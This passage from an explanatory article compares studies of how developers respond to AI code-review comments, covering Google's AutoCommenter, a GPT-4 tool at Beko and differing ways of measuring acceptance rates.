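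A correct comment that used none of the keywords counted as noise. The researchers didn't measure noise in the merged pull requests, so they can't show that noise was lower there or that it led projects to abandon changes. Some of the 13 "agents" weren't comparable to a chat model. The one with the most pull requests (36 of the 98) was GitHub's security bot, which posts warnings from code scanners.

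### ChatGPT links and Google's AutoCommenter

Before review agents were common, some developers asked ChatGPT about a change and linked to the conversation in a review comment. *Automated Code Review In Practice* summarises a study by Watanabe and colleagues of 229 such comments from 179 GitHub projects. Developers reacted negatively to ChatGPT's answers in 30.7% of cases, often because they saw no extra benefit in the answers.

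This is closer than any of the agent studies to how people use a general-purpose chat model. But someone had already thought each answer worth sharing, so the reactions can't show how many answers developers read and discarded in private.

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, Google's AutoCommenter. It used a model that Google had trained for several programming tasks, not a chat model. The model learned to review code from past comments in which reviewers had linked to the company's coding guidelines. It looked for violations in C++, Java, Python and Go, and linked its comments to the relevant guideline. About 3,000 volunteers started using AutoCommenter in July 2022, and all of Google's developers had it by October 2023.

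Many of these guidelines have exceptions. In old code, for example, a name can break the rules for good reason, so a comment can be right about the rule and still be unwelcome. The model gave each prediction a confidence score, and Google withheld predictions below a threshold and filtered out others it considered low in quality.

Developers could vote on the comments they saw, and reviewers could press a "Please fix" button to insist on a change. The votes cover only the comments Google chose to post, and would probably have been less favourable if Google had posted everything the model produced.

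### One tool in three projects at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* is also the source of the widely cited finding that developers resolved about 74% of a tool's comments. The study took place at the home appliance manufacturer Beko, which used a GPT-4 tool based on Qodo's open-source software. The projects used languages such as Java, C# and TypeScript, but not Python.

Pull request authors at Beko had to label each comment before they could complete the pull request. "Resolved" meant they had made the suggested change, "won't fix" meant the comment was wrong or they couldn't apply it, and "closed" meant they had left the code alone for another reason. Of 1,408 comments on merged pull requests, they labelled 73.8% as "resolved" and 21.3% as "won't fix". Because authors had to choose between these labels, the resolved rate should be more meaningful than a count of resolved threads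 on GitHub.

The labels may still be too favourable. The researchers acknowledge that developers may have marked comments "resolved" without acting on them. They also left out comments that had no final label, many of which had arrived after the pull request was closed.

The effect on speed varied by project. The table shows the average time from opening a pull request to closing it.

| Project | Before the tool | With the tool |
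|---|---|---|
| E-commerce portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| AI platform | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min |

The researchers suggest that pull requests took longer overall because their authors had more comments to deal with. The tool posted an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, while the number of human comments hardly changed (0.31 before and 0.28 after).

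But the study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes at the company may have contributed. The overall average would also have risen if more of the later pull requests came from the AI platform, where they had always taken longest.

Pull request authors resolved 55% of the tool's comments in the e-commerce project and 90% in the AI project. Yet they rated its reviews higher in the e-commerce project, with an average of 4.0 on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 3.0 in the AI project. The ratings cover only 38 pull requests across the three projects, but they suggest that a team can like a tool's reviews and still turn down nearly half of its comments.

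### The tool, the project or the way of counting

The studies differ in several ways at once, as this table shows. The figures in brackets are for human reviewers.

| Study | What counts as success | Out of | Rate | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Author labels the comment resolved | Labelled comments on merged pull requests | 74% | No |
| *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* | Someone resolves the thread | All comments by three agents | 71% | Only Python projects |
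| Chowdhury and colleagues | Project merges the pull request | Pull requests with comments only from agents | 45% (68%) | No separate results |
| Lin and colleagues | Reply accepts the comment | Comments with a reply | 36% | Included |
| Zhong and colleagues | Merged code adopts the suggestion | Comments with replacement code | 17% (57%) | No separate results |
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes address the comment | English comments on merged pull requests | 1–19% (60%) | Included |

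The two highest rates come from studies in which a click was enough to count as acceptance, while the two lowest come from studies that checked the code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* cites a study by Goldman and colleagues in which 60% to 70% of model comments stayed unresolved. This figure is not directly comparable with the 71% resolved rate, because Goldman and colleagues looked for later changes near the comment instead of closed threads.

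Acceptance rates differ between projects even when the tool and the measure stay the same. At Beko, they ranged from 55% to 90%, a spread about as wide as the gap between the Python study and the CodeRabbit study. The code in one project may have suited the tool better, or one team may have been quicker to choose "resolved".

The tool matters too, although its effect is harder to isolate. In Sun and colleagues' study, developers addressed 6.5% and 19.2% of comments from the two tools that commented on specific blocks of changed lines, compared with 0.9% and 4.2% for the two that commented on whole files. But each project used only one of the tools, so some of the difference may come from the projects.

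Acceptance rates may differ less among current agents. Zhong and colleagues compared seven of them by how often a related code change followed a thread the agent had started. Only Claude Code differed significantly from the average, at 22.5% compared with 31.2%. Cursor did not, even though it reported almost nothing but defects.

None of these studies ran different tools on the same pull requests and tracked how developers responded, so a team can't use published acceptance rates to choose between tools.

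A team can learn more from its own records, particularly if developers note why they reject a comment. These notes would at least separate false alarms from deliberate choices, but only if developers record their reasons carefully. The researchers at Beko weren't sure that developers there had always chosen the right label.
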